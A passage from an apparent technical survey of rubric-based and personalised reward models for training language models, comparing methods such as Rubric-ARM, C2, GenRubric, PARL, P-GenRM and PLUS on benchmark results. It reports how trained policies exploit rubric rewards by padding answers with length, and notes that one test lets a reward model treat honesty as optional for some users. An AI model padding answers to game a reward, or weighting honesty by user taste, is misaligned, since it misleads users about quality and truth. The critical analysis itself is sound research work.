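The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy with each kind of rubric on JudgeBench and on PPE, a set of about 10,000 human preferences between chatbot answers.

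| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the prompt | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written from the prompt and eight answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Split and filtered, weights chosen by a model | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| Split and filtered, whitened weights | 73.3% | 73.7% |

The JudgeBench subset has only 350 pairs, so a difference of three points is about ten pairs. PPE is better evidence for the later steps. Writing the rubric after seeing the answers did not beat using no rubric on PPE, but splitting and filtering added 6.5 points and whitening added another 2.5.

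The choice of sample answers also matters. In an ablation on JudgeBench, accuracy with whitened weights fell from 73.3% to 62.3% when all the samples came from GPT-4o, but only to 72.4% when they all came from Gemini. Many JudgeBench questions have a correct answer, so Gemini may have helped by solving problems that GPT-4o could not, rather than by providing a useful contrast. In another ablation, changing the number of rejected proposals before stopping had little effect on the whitened version. Neither ablation removed a filter, so each filter's separate contribution is unknown.

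Shen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on 4,000 prompts from real users, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The reward rose by about 150% during training, compared with 10–20% for simpler rubrics. This comparison is weak evidence, because each run measured the reward with its own rubric, and harder criteria leave more room for improvement. The results on HealthBench-Hard, which uses physicians' rubrics, are more informative. Scores rose by 16.0 points for instruction following, 12.5 for completeness and 5.5 for accuracy.

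### Rewarding a generator for correct verdicts

Rubric-RM learns by imitation, so its generator gets no feedback on whether its own rubrics lead to correct judgements. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a team that includes everyone who worked on OpenRubrics, add that feedback. In their method, Rubric-ARM, the generator writes a rubric $r$ from the prompt alone, and the judge uses it to choose between two answers. Both models train towards the same objective:

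$$\max_{\theta_r,\theta_j}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}(o=o^\star)\bigr]$$

Here $\theta_r$ and $\theta_j$ are the parameters of the generator and the judge, $o$ is the judge's choice and $o^\star$ is the answer labelled as preferred. The expression in brackets is 1 when $o = o^\star$ and 0 otherwise.

After an initial imitation stage, training with GRPO alternates between the judge and the rubric generator. While the judge trains, the rubrics stay fixed, and the judge receives one reward for choosing correctly and another for addressing every criterion in the required format. While the generator trains, the judge stays fixed, and a rubric receives a reward of 1 if it leads the judge to the preferred answer. If both models changed at once, a rubric's reward could rise or fall because the judge had changed. Xu and colleagues also show that, under an assumption about the relative size of the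 two models' gradients, updates to the generator are noisier early in training, so they train the judge first.

Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% on the ten tests used for Rubric-RM, which scored 70.1% in the same comparison. Training the generator first lowered the average to 72.4%, and removing the format reward lowered it to 72.6%. Most of each drop comes from one test of precise instruction following, where the score fell from 41.9% to 24.4% with the generator trained first and to 25.6% without the format reward. On the other nine tests, the full method averaged 78.4%, compared with 77.6% and 77.8% for the same two changes. Neither ablation trains both models at once, so the benefit of alternating between them remains untested.

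Rubric-ARM trains the judge to use whatever rubric it receives, but it would do better to ignore some of them. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) tested the effect of rubric quality on 300 pairs from the hard subset of RM-Bench, in which the worse answer has the more appealing style. A judge trained from Qwen3-8B was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with rubrics that GPT-5 had rated as good and 49.3% with rubrics it had rated as poor. GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they distinguished between the two answers, so some of the difference between good and poor rubrics comes from how they were selected.

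C2 trains the judge, which Kawabata and Sugawara call the verifier, to recognise misleading rubrics. To create training examples, the base model writes 16 rubrics for each preference pair. The method then measures how each rubric $r$ changes the base model's margin, the log-probability it gives to the better answer minus the log-probability it gives to the worse one. With $m_\emptyset$ for the margin without a rubric, the labels are:

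$$\text{helpful: } m(r)>\max(0,m_\emptyset)\qquad \text{misleading: } m(r)<\min(0,m_\emptyset)$$

Suppose the margin without a rubric is 0.4, which gives the better answer a probability of about 60%. A rubric that raises the margin to 0.9 is labelled helpful, and one that lowers it to −0.5 is labelled misleading. A rubric that lowers it to 0.2 gets neither label, because the base model still favours the better answer.

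The method keeps the strongest helpful rubric and the strongest misleading one. The generator learns from these pairs by direct preference optimisation, with the helpful rubric as the preferred output in each. The verifier trains with GRPO and receives separate rewards for using the correct format, choosing the better answer and labelling the rubric correctly. When the verifier later labels a rubric misleading, it judges the two answers again without the rubric.

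With Qwen3-8B, C2 averaged 78.5% on four tests, compared with 74.7% for a judge trained on the same preferences without rubrics. Both figures are means of three training runs. The ablation used three of the tests:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full C2 | 83.5% |
| Generator without training | 82.0% |
| Judge that can't reject rubrics | 81.2% |
| No misleading rubrics in training | 80.7% |

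Learning from bad rubrics therefore helped more than improving the generator. In a separate experiment where nine in ten rubrics were poor, C2 still scored 70%, while the ordinary judge scored 52%. With the weaker Tulu3-8B-SFT as the base model and mostly good rubrics, however, C2 scored 51% and the ordinary judge 53%, apparently because the verifier rejected useful rubrics.

### Rewarding criteria for separating answers

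Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenRubric*, object that criteria learned from preference pairs may distinguish the available answers without covering everything the prompt requires. After a first stage of imitation, their generator trains on prompts alone. It writes eight rubrics for each prompt, and a fixed model writes one answer to satisfy each rubric. The same model then checks every answer against every rubric. Criterion $k$ of rubric $i$ earns the reward

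$$r_{ik}=r_i^{\text{comp}}+0.1\,d_i^{\text{group}}+0.1\,d_{ik}-0.1\,u_{ik}$$

The largest term, $r_i^{\text{comp}}$, measures comprehensiveness as the average share of the available points that rubric $i$'s answer earns across all eight rubrics. An answer written for a narrow rubric should score poorly on the others. The next two terms reward separation between answers. $d_i^{\text{group}}$ is the standard deviation of the rubric's scores across the answers, and $d_{ik}$ is the standard deviation of criterion $k$'s verdicts. The last term, $u_{ik}$, penalises duplication. It is the number of other criteria in the rubric whose verdicts match criterion $k$'s on every answer, divided by the total number of criteria.

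For the four emails in the earlier table, "states the new date" has a $d_{ik}$ of 0 because every email meets it, and "offers a remedy" has 0 because none does. "Gives the cause", which two of the four meet, has the maximum of 0.5. If the rubric also contained "explains what went wrong" and the same two emails met it, both criteria would have a $u_{ik}$ of 1/5. Because the penalty depends only on verdicts, "offers a remedy" and "names a contact person" would also count as duplicates if no email met either, even though the client might want both.

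Chen and colleagues tested the rubrics by using them to rank eight models' answers to 700 questions in medicine, finance, law and research. They compared each ranking with the ranking from an expert's rubric, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Rubrics from the 8-billion-parameter generator had a correlation of 0.324 before reinforcement learning. Training on comprehensiveness alone raised it to 0.438, and adding the other three terms raised it to 0.452.

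Separating answers and avoiding duplicates thus contributed little of the gain. Tripling any one of the three coefficients lowered the correlation to between 0.417 and 0.428, below the result for comprehensiveness alone. GenRubric's comprehensiveness term measures agreement among rubrics from the same generator, so if all eight rubrics omit a requirement, no answer loses points for missing it. Chen and colleagues did not train a policy on these rubrics.

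### When the better answer is also longer

Comparing two answers shows how they differ, but not which differences matter. In one preference pair from *C2*, the question is "How can I make bubble solution?" The worse answer is a single sentence that recommends water and vinegar and leaves out soap. The better answer gives two recipes with dish soap, instructions for making wands and a list of tips. The generated rubric covers accurate ingredients, but it also has a criterion for "multiple detailed recipes" with variations and tips.

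The rubric ranks this pair correctly, but as a training reward it would penalise a short answer with one correct recipe, which is probably all the user needs. The policy would learn to add a second recipe and more tips.

The OpenRubrics filter would keep this rubric because the rubric selects the preferred answer. A hard rule could stop the padding only if the user had asked for a short answer. C2's verifier could have rejected the rubric but labelled it helpful. C2's training does little to prevent this, since a rubric counts as misleading only if it moves the base model towards the worse answer. The rubric also opens with an argument that the longer answer is better, which can influence the verifier before it applies any criterion.

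Rubric-ARM's generator isn't given the answers, so it can't copy "multiple recipes" from this pair. But if the preferred answers in its training data are usually longer, training will tend to reward criteria that favour extra detail. It would discourage those criteria only if the data contained enough pairs in which the longer answer was worse.

With recursive decomposition, the outcome depends on the sample answers. The method would discard the criterion if Llama3-8B gave several recipes and GPT-4o gave only one. If three or more of the eight samples gave several recipes, it would instead split the criterion, perhaps into separate criteria for variations and tips, which would reward even more padding. Whitening might then reduce the weight of these new criteria, since the same answers would tend to meet them all. GenRubric avoids the pair, but an answer with several recipes would probably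 also satisfy its other rubrics, so the comprehensiveness reward wouldn't discourage the criterion.

None of the five methods would reliably catch the error, although the test results suggest that some resist superficial differences fairly well. C2's largest gain with Qwen3-8B was on RM-Bench, where accuracy rose from 81.3% to 87.8%. On the chat portion of RM-Bench, Rubric-ARM scored 69.2%. Rubric-RM first scored 62.2%, below the 64.2% of Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning, but Xu and colleagues later reported 65.7% for Rubric-RM.

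The evidence from trained policies is less reassuring, because much of the gain seems to come from longer answers. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using Rubric-ARM to compare each sampled answer with a reference answer from the same policy. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 33.5% to 56.2%, but only from 36.2% to 44.8% after a correction for length. Training with RM-R1, which doesn't use a separate rubric generator, gave a similar pattern (53.2% before the correction and 42.7% after), so rubrics aren't the only possible cause of the longer answers.

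The evidence conflicts on whether a policy trained on Rubric-RM's preferences gives short or long answers. Liu and colleagues first reported a win rate of 38.8%, which rose to 50.5% after correcting for length. This suggests that the policy's answers were short. Xu and colleagues list 47.0% before the correction and 41.3% after it for the same method, and this drop suggests that the answers were long.

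GenRubric's comparison with expert rubrics tests the other half of the objection, that important requirements may be missing. The correlation was 0.452 for GenRubric, 0.261 for Rubric-RM and 0.244 for Rubric-ARM. Narrow criteria could explain the two lower correlations, but so could rubric length. Rubric-RM's and Rubric-ARM's rubrics average fewer than 200 tokens, compared with about 1,250 for GenRubric's, and a rubric with few criteria gives more answers the same score.

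A more direct remedy would be to change the answers. Suppose a developer adds a short answer with one correct recipe and a long answer with two vinegar recipes. The criterion "multiple detailed recipes" then favours the wrong answer, while "uses dish soap" still favours the right one. Mehta and colleagues' rubric writers already edit reference answers this way to check the judge, and the same edits could check whether a criterion rewards the right difference.

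## Inferring criteria for an individual user

The differences that matter between two answers can depend on who asked. "Multiple detailed recipes" is a bad criterion for most people who ask how to make bubble solution, but a teacher planning an afternoon for thirty children might want several detailed recipes. Few people will write out criteria for a chatbot, so the methods in this section infer a user's preferences from what the user has written or chosen before.

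### What may vary between users

A developer first has to decide which criteria a user's history may change. Tone, length and depth are obvious candidates, and so is whether to open with an apology, since account managers differ on this. Accuracy should stay fixed. If delivery moves to 17 March, an answer that gives 10 March is wrong whatever the user prefers. Safety should stay fixed too, partly because an unsafe answer can harm people other than the user.

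Research systems don't always separate a user's preferences from requirements such as accuracy and safety. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes two rubrics inferred for the same user. Accuracy gets 20 points out of 100 for a music recommendation and 25 for a question about moral responsibility, while safety gets 5 in both. In a weighted sum, an unsafe music recommendation would lose fewer points than an uncreative one, since creativity is worth 10. The weights can also contradict the reasoning behind them. According to the analysis for the moral question, this user cares much more about values when the topic is ethical, yet values get 5 points there, compared with 10 for music.

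A safer design would first screen answers with shared criteria for accuracy and safety, much as OpenRubrics does with its hard rules. The user's history would then affect only how the reward ranks the answers that pass.

### Criteria from a user's own writing

In *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) infer a rubric from texts a person has written. They set three principles for their method, PARL. Representativeness means the rubric covers the main features of the person's writing. User-consistency means its criteria hold across the person's texts. Discriminativeness means the rubric separates the person's own text from a good text by a model.

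The method has three steps:

1. A rubric generator, Qwen3-8B, reads up to ten of the user's latest texts, along with the task behind each one, and writes criteria that each test a single feature.
2. A judge checks every criterion against the same texts and discards those that the texts don't meet consistently. At the strictest setting, a criterion survives only if every text meets it.
3. During training, the judge applies the surviving criteria to another text by the user, which the generator hasn't seen, and to several imitations of it. The generator earns a reward if the real text scores higher.

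The second step is a limited check because the generator has already read those texts. It removes criteria that the generator made up, but a criterion that describes a coincidence in the ten texts can still pass. PARL penalises such criteria only in the third step, which uses an unseen text. That step happens only in training, so for a new user PARL repeats just the first two.

The imitations come from five versions of Qwen3-8B. One knows nothing about the user, one reads some of the user's past texts, and three have trained on users' writing by fine-tuning, GRPO or both. Let $S(y)$ be the average probability, across the criteria, that the judge gives to the verdict "met". With $y^\star$ for the real text and $y'$ for an imitation, the main part of the reward is

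$$\Gamma=\prod_{y'}\sigma\bigl(20\,[S(y^\star)-S(y')]\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns 0 into 0.5 and large positive numbers into values near 1. If the real text scores 0.9 and all five imitations score 0.8, each factor is 0.88 and $\Gamma$ is 0.53. If one of the imitations scores 0.9 instead, $\Gamma$ falls to 0.30, and if it scores 1.0, $\Gamma$ falls to 0.07. A rubric therefore earns little unless the real text beats every imitation.

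Qiu and colleagues tried two forms of the full reward:

$$R_A=10\,C\,S(y^\star)\,\Gamma\qquad R_B=10\,C\,\Gamma$$

The factor $C$ is 0.5 for a rubric with one criterion and 1 for a longer one. In the first example, PARL-A gives a reward of 4.8 and PARL-B gives 5.3. If the real text had scored only 0.5 and the imitations 0.4, PARL-B would still give 5.3, but PARL-A would give 2.7. PARL-B can thus favour a rubric on which the user's own text scores only 0.5, as long as the imitations score lower.

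The tests used Amazon reviews by 2,242 people, Reddit posts by 2,452 and news headlines by 827, with Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct as the judge. A text passed only if it met every criterion in the user's rubric. The table shows the share of real texts that passed minus the share for the best imitator, in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

| Rubric generator | Reviews | Reddit posts | Headlines |
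|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | +0.1 | −0.7 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | +0.7 | +0.4 | −2.2 |
| Trained only to fit the real text | 0.0 | −3.1 | −0.1 |
| PARL-A | +2.6 | +7.8 | +1.8 |
| PARL-B | +0.3 | +3.6 | +5.4 |

The third row shows why the imitations are necessary. A generator rewarded only when the real text scores well learns to write criteria that almost any text meets.

PARL's rubrics filter out most generic text but barely separate a person's writing from the best imitations of it. With PARL-A's rubrics for reviews, 93.1% of real texts passed, compared with 90.5% of texts from a model trained with both fine-tuning and GRPO to write like the user, and 27.2% from a model given no information about the user. The small gap between real texts and the best imitations could mean that the rubrics miss something or that the imitations are good, and this test doesn't distinguish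 between these explanations.

Training also made the method usable for more people. The untrained Qwen3-8B produced a rubric with at least one surviving criterion for only 49.1% of reviewers, while PARL-A did so for 99.3%, with an average of four criteria per rubric. When Qiu and colleagues changed the reward to favour longer rubrics, the average rose to 6.6, but the best imitator then passed slightly more often than the real reviewers.

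The same five imitators appear in both training and testing, so the generator might have learned their quirks. Texts from four other trained imitators, which were not used in the generator's training, passed PARL-A's review rubrics 77% to 87% of the time, still below the 93.1% for real texts. But these four were also built on Qwen3-8B.

A more serious worry is that models wrote all the competing texts. A criterion such as "uses sentence fragments" might separate most people from most models without capturing anything specific to one person. There is some evidence against this. When the generator had no history to read, the real reviews' pass rate was 1.8 points below that of the best imitation, so general signs of human writing were not enough to set the real reviews apart. Scoring one reviewer's text with another reviewer's rubric would test this more directly.

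Qiu and colleagues built PARL to evaluate personalised text, and they leave policy training to future work. Its success at telling texts apart does not show that its rubrics would train a better policy. Four criteria about style may be enough to recognise a reviewer, but a policy could meet all four by writing a review with no useful information about the product. The rubrics also describe how the user writes, which is not always how the user wants to be answered. If the user is a manager, they would be better suited to drafting an email in her voice than to explaining a contract to her.

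### Criteria from a user's choices

P-GenRM starts from preference pairs, which are closer to what a person wants from an assistant. The model receives the current prompt, three of the user's past pairs and any preferences the user has stated. It writes a persona, a short description of the user in this situation, then derives weighted criteria from it and scores each candidate answer. For the late-project email, the persona might be an account manager who shortens drafts and dislikes excuses, and the rubric would give more weight to the word limit and less to the cause of the delay.

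Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 models to do this in three stages. In the first, the model imitates personas, rubrics and scores that OpenAI's o3 wrote with access to both past choices and stated preferences. In the second, it no longer sees the stated preferences and trains with GRPO on the reward

$$R=0.5\,p+o$$

Here $o$ is 1 if the answer the user chose gets the higher score and 0 otherwise. $p$ is a grade from 0 to 1, given by another model, for how well the evaluation covers the user's stated preferences, or inferred ones where the user stated none. An evaluation that scores the chosen answer higher but covers none of these preferences gets a reward of 1, and one that covers them all but does not score the chosen answer higher gets 0.5. In the third stage, the share of difficult pairs gradually rises and the reward no longer includes $p$.

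The first dataset covers 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The second covers 720 users from PRISM, a collection of conversations that are often about values and controversial topics. The table gives accuracy at predicting which answer the user preferred, with Llama-3.1-8B as the base model.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model that ignores the user | 67.2% | 63.3% |
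| SynthesizeMe, with a fixed persona | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM after the first stage | 66.8% | 57.1% |
| P-GenRM after the second stage | 71.1% | 63.8% |
| P-GenRM after all three stages | 72.7% | 65.3% |

These are means of five runs, with standard errors of about two points on Chatbot Arena and below one on PRISM. Knowing the user raised accuracy by 5.5 points on one dataset and 2.0 on the other. The gain came from training the model to get the choices right. Writing personas and rubrics in the style of o3 did not help by itself, since the model after the first stage was less accurate than one that ignored the user.

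Zhang and colleagues also used P-GenRM to train a policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Three other models scored the policy's answers on a five-point scale, and its score rose from 2.95 to 3.35.

### Borrowing from similar users

A new user may have made only one or two choices, so P-GenRM draws on the preferences of people with similar tastes, as shopping sites do when they recommend products. It converts each preference analysis into a vector and groups the vectors into 50 clusters. Further training adjusts the centre of each cluster, called a user prototype, so that it helps predict which answers the cluster's members chose. The model assigns a new user to the nearest prototype and searches that cluster for the most similar users.

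To score an answer, the model writes $m$ separate evaluations for the user and one for each of $n$ similar users, then adds the two averages:

$$s=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}s_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{w=1}^{n}s'_w$$

The similar users' average has the same weight as the user's own average, regardless of how many evaluations each includes. If the user has 16 evaluations and the similar users have 8 in total, each of the 8 has twice the weight of each of the 16.

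| Evaluations for the user | For similar users | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 0 | 8 | 66.9% | 57.7% |
| 16 | 0 | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 32 | 0 | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 | 8 | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 | 16 | 72.6% | 64.6% |

Adding eight similar users to 16 evaluations helped about as much as adding 16 more evaluations for the same user, so the main benefit is less computation. Similar users were a poor substitute for the user, and consulting 16 of them eliminated the gain.

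These users all had three preference pairs. In a separate experiment on Chatbot Arena, accuracy was 59.8% with one pair per user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. With one or two pairs, the model was less accurate than the reward model that ignores the user, which scored 67.2%. The accuracy with three pairs matches that of P-GenRM without similar users, so the experiment apparently doesn't show whether prototypes would help a user with only one pair.

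Zhang and colleagues tested P-GenRM on new users with LaMP-QA, a set of questions from a community question site, using three past interactions per user. P-GenRM ranked answers from six models, and its rankings had an average correlation of 0.638 with the reference rankings across three topic areas, compared with 0.619 for the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B. With only six items to rank, the correlation in each area can change only in steps of 0.057, so the lead of 0.019 equals one step in one area.

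### Raw history or inferred criteria

A simpler approach, pasting the user's history into the judge's prompt, made existing reward models less accurate in *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, each from a different user. Each user also described what they needed, and LaMP-QA turns each description into about five rubric aspects, which are points that a good answer for that person should address. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that addressed these points and one that avoided them.

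Human raters scored the first kind of answer about 4.9 out of 5 for how well it met the personal aspects, and the second kind about 1.5. Ma and colleagues say that the answers differ only in this respect, but the second kind also scored 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness. A model can therefore often pick the right answer without knowing anything about the user. The most accurate model, Gemini-3-Flash, was right 72.4% to 75.9% of the time, depending on the topic.

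The raw profile consisted of ten relevant questions from the user's past, with their descriptions. Ma and colleagues suggest that the profile lowered accuracy because the reward models had never trained on such input. They therefore trained a planner, a model that predicts the rubric aspects from the question and the profile. When reward models received these predictions instead of the profile, their accuracy returned to the level without a profile and often exceeded it.

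The planner also reads the question, so part of this recovery may come from predicting what anyone asking that question would want. Comparing this planner with one trained on questions alone would show how much the user's history adds.

Adding information about the user sometimes makes a reward model more accurate. Ma and colleagues trained five kinds of personalised reward model with and without a description of the user and tested each on three topics. The description raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B as the base model, but in only 5 of 15 with Llama-3.2-3B.

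When given the true rubric aspects, Gemini-3-Flash was right 97.8% to 99.1% of the time, 23 to 25 points above the best result without them. Ma and colleagues attribute this gap to reward models' inability to infer what users want, but no model could infer all of it. The true aspects come from what the person wrote about the current question, and their past questions may contain no sign of, for example, a new dispute with a supervisor. The oracle test was also easy because the same model had written both answers to fit or avoid those aspects.

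High accuracy on this benchmark only weakly predicts how useful a reward model is in training. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and compared the resulting policies. The correlation between a reward model's rank on the benchmark and its policy's rank was 0.37, though this was higher than for two older personalised benchmarks. InternLM2-1.8B, the least accurate of the six, produced the second-best policy.

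### A summary in place of criteria

*Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes PLUS, a method that uses a short summary of the user's preferences instead of criteria. A summariser writes the summary from the user's past conversations, and the reward model takes it as input along with the prompt and the answer it scores.

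Training alternates between the reward model and the summariser, as in Rubric-ARM. The reward model learns to give the user's preferred answer a higher score than the other one. The summariser's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the user's choice. A summary that raises this probability from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the reward from −0.69 to −0.22.

This training changes what the summaries contain. In an artificial test, half the users preferred to talk about dogs and half about cats. One summary produced without the training described a taste for "short, factual information", which was irrelevant. One produced with it recorded that the user wanted to know about cats and not dogs.

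In a harder test built from the UltraFeedback dataset, each user prefers either helpfulness or honesty. The table shows how accurately a reward model based on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct predicted their choices.

| What the reward model knows about the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.1% |
| Past conversations in full | 59.6% |
| Summary from an untrained summariser | 59.9% |
| Summary from PLUS | 69.4% |
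| The user's true preference | 69.1% |

Even summaries by GPT-4o, paired with a larger reward model, reached only 59.3%. This is consistent with the planner's result, where the full history helped very little until a model had learned which parts of it predict the user's choices. But the test treats honesty as a user preference. A reward model that does well on it has learned to give honesty less weight for some users, which a deployed system should not do.

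The gains were smaller with real people. On PRISM, PLUS correctly predicted 62.9% of the choices that users from the training data made in new conversations, compared with 59.8% for a reward model that ignored the user. PLUS and the other personalised reward models did poorly on users they had not been trained on. Even so, for 308 new users, GPT-4o's answers with the summary beat its usual answers 72% of the time, according to a reward model trained with access to users' survey responses about what they wanted.

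A summary can hold a fact that matters for many prompts, such as the manager's main client reading little English, without a separate criterion for each prompt. A user can also read and correct it. But unlike a rubric, the summary doesn't show how many points an answer loses for ignoring that fact. The published results don't settle whether summaries or rubrics work better. P-GenRM's 65.3% on PRISM is higher than PLUS's 62.9%, but P-GenRM used a model 16 times larger and a different selection of the data.

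### Habit, short histories and changing tastes

People's past behaviour may reflect habit more than considered preference. Suppose the manager's last ten late notices all leave the new date until the final paragraph, but she has never thought about it and would put the date first if asked. PARL's consistency check would keep the criterion "gives the new date in the final paragraph", because all ten emails meet it. If the imitations gave the date first, training would favour the criterion even more, because PARL is designed to find regular features that models don't reproduce.

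An earlier method, *RLPF* (2024), explicitly targets a user's habits. It rewards a summary of the user when another model can use that summary to predict the user's next activity.

Choices between two answers are better evidence, because the user has at least compared them. But P-GenRM and PLUS learn to predict whatever the user chose, including an answer that won because it was longer or more flattering. In a preliminary experiment on part of PRISM, Zhang and colleagues measured how well o3 predicted users' choices when given different information about them. Its accuracy was 62.4% with no information about the user, 64.0% with an inferred persona and 64.2% with the user's own instructions about style. With both, plus the user's ratings of what matters in an answer, it reached 66.2%. Stated and inferred preferences therefore seem to contain partly different information. The experiment can't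 show which to follow when they conflict, because it always counts the user's choice as correct.

Two of the tests come closer to measuring considered preferences. The judge behind PLUS's 72% had learned from users' survey answers, and the aspects in Personalized RewardBench come from people's own accounts of what they needed. Neither test had people check whether the inferred preferences were right. Nam and colleagues suggest letting users edit their summaries. A rubric would be even easier to edit, since the manager could delete the line about the final paragraph. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that only the user can ultimately define their preferences.

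The studies tested short histories more thoroughly. P-GenRM's experiment used one to four pairs, and Qiu and colleagues varied the number of past reviews given to PARL-A. With two reviews, the best imitation's pass rate was 0.7 points higher than the real text's. The real text led by 0.2 points with five reviews, 1.9 with eight and 2.6 with ten. A general rubric is probably better for a user with only a few past texts or choices.

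Changes in a user's preferences over time have received the least attention. PARL treats preferences as fixed, and PLUS's main test on PRISM assumes they stay the same from one topic to the next. P-GenRM writes a new persona for each prompt. With o3 as the judge, this approach reached 63.9% on PRISM, compared with 58.5% for SynthesizeMe's fixed persona, but that is evidence about differences between situations, not change over time.

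In PARL, each test text was the user's most recent. Under PARL-A, 7% of reviewers, 15% of Reddit users and 17% of headline writers had a test text that failed at least one criterion drawn from their own earlier work. Their tastes may have changed, the criteria may have described a coincidence in the earlier texts, or the judge may have made mistakes. If changing tastes were the main cause, the failure rate should rise with the time between the earlier texts and the new one.

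## Training one model on rubrics that differ between users

An email that opens with an apology might score 0.9 under one account manager's rubric and 0.4 under another's, and both scores can be right. But most developers will train one policy for all users, so that policy has to learn from conflicting rewards for the same text.

The policy first needs information about which user it is answering. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Correctness to Preference* that a policy that adapts to each user's preferences does at least as well on average as one that treats all users alike. Suppose half the managers prefer the apology 90% of the time and the other half prefer it 20% of the time. A policy that always apologises gives managers what they prefer 55% of the time, and one that apologises only to the first half raises this to 85%. The proof assumes that the policy has access to these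 preferences, which a short history may not reveal.

### A baseline for each user

The training algorithm also has to compare each answer with the right baseline. Suppose the policy writes two emails for each of two managers and scores them with that manager's rubric:

| Email | Reward | Minus the pooled mean (0.55) | Minus the manager's own mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manager, better | 0.9 | +0.35 | +0.1 |
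| First manager, worse | 0.7 | +0.15 | −0.1 |
| Second manager, better | 0.4 | −0.15 | +0.1 |
| Second manager, worse | 0.2 | −0.35 | −0.1 |

With the pooled mean, training reinforces the first manager's worse email and discourages the second manager's better one. The second manager's emails may score lower only because her rubric contains harder criteria.

The pooled mean does less lasting damage than the table suggests. Training raises the probability of both of the first manager's emails, but it pushes the better one up more strongly, and making one email more likely makes others less likely. Before clipping, subtracting a constant that doesn't depend on the answer doesn't change the average update over many samples. But with only a few answers per prompt, the wrong constant adds a lot of noise.

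A pooled standard deviation has a more lasting effect. If one manager's scores typically vary by 0.2 and another's by 0.02, dividing both sets of scores by the same number gives the second manager a tenth of the first's influence on training.

Zhang, Li and colleagues put a limit on the combined error. For user $u$ and query $q$, let $V_u$ and $\sigma_u$ be the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that user's answers, and let $V_{\text{pool}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{pool}}$ be the same quantities across all users with that query. If both standard deviations are at least $\sigma_{\min}>0$, the difference between the pooled advantage and the user's correct advantage is at most

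$$\frac{|V_u-V_{\text{pool}}|}{\sigma_{\min}+\epsilon}+\frac{|R-V_u|\,|\sigma_u-\sigma_{\text{pool}}|}{(\sigma_{\min}+\epsilon)^2}$$

where $R$ is the answer's reward and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The first term comes from using the wrong mean and the second from using the wrong standard deviation. For the first manager's worse email, the correct normalised advantage is −1 and the pooled one is +0.56, an error of 1.56. The bound allows an error of up to 4.2, so it is far from tight here.

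### Whether GRPO mixes users at all

If every answer in a group belongs to the same user and query, the pooled mean is the user's own mean and the error is zero. GRPO normally forms groups this way, because each group contains answers to one prompt and a personalised prompt includes information about the user. For example, when Qiu and colleagues trained PARL's rubric generator with GRPO, each group held five rubrics written from one user's history.

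The experiments in *From Correctness to Preference* seem to form groups this way too. The policy receives both the user's profile and the query. For the harder of its two personal-assistant benchmarks, the study combined 200 instructions with 16 user profiles to make 3,200 separate tasks. The paper doesn't explain how answers for different users would end up in the same group, but that could happen if a developer grouped answers by request text alone or normalised rewards across a whole batch. The simplest fix is to define each group by both user and request.

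The paper's own remedy, PARPO, computes two advantages for each answer and adds them with weights. One compares general quality within the group. The other compares the answer's personal reward with the baseline

$$b=\max\left(\bar R_{\text{pers}},\ m_u-\gamma\sqrt{v_u}\right)$$

and divides the difference by $\sqrt{v_u}$. Here $\bar R_{\text{pers}}$ is the group's mean personal reward, $m_u$ and $v_u$ are the running mean and variance of the user's past personal rewards, and $\gamma$ sets a margin. According to the paper, this keeps the baseline from rising too far above the user's usual reward. But taking a maximum can only keep it from falling too far below. In an ordinary group, the baseline is just the group's mean, as in GRPO.

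Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, replace the group's mean and standard deviation entirely. Their method, P-GRPO, uses the history of all rewards for users with similar preferences. They show that the resulting advantage has two parts:

$$\tilde A_i=\frac{\sigma_G}{\sigma_p}A_i+\frac{\mu_G-\mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

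$A_i$ is the usual GRPO advantage, $\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the historical ones. The second part raises or lowers every answer in the group by the same amount.

Suppose the first manager's emails usually average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a difficult request produces emails that score 0.6 and 0.5. GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1. If similar users have the same history, P-GRPO gives them −2 and −3. With $\gamma=1$, PARPO's personal advantages are −1 and −2. P-GRPO and PARPO both discourage the better email because the request was hard, much as the pooled mean discouraged the second manager's better email because her rubric was strict.

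When all the answers in a group score the same, GRPO provides no learning signal, but a historical baseline still shows whether the answers are good or bad by that user's standards. A historical baseline also avoids a problem that arises when scores differ only slightly, where GRPO divides by a tiny standard deviation and turns trivial differences into large advantages.

### Results with historical baselines

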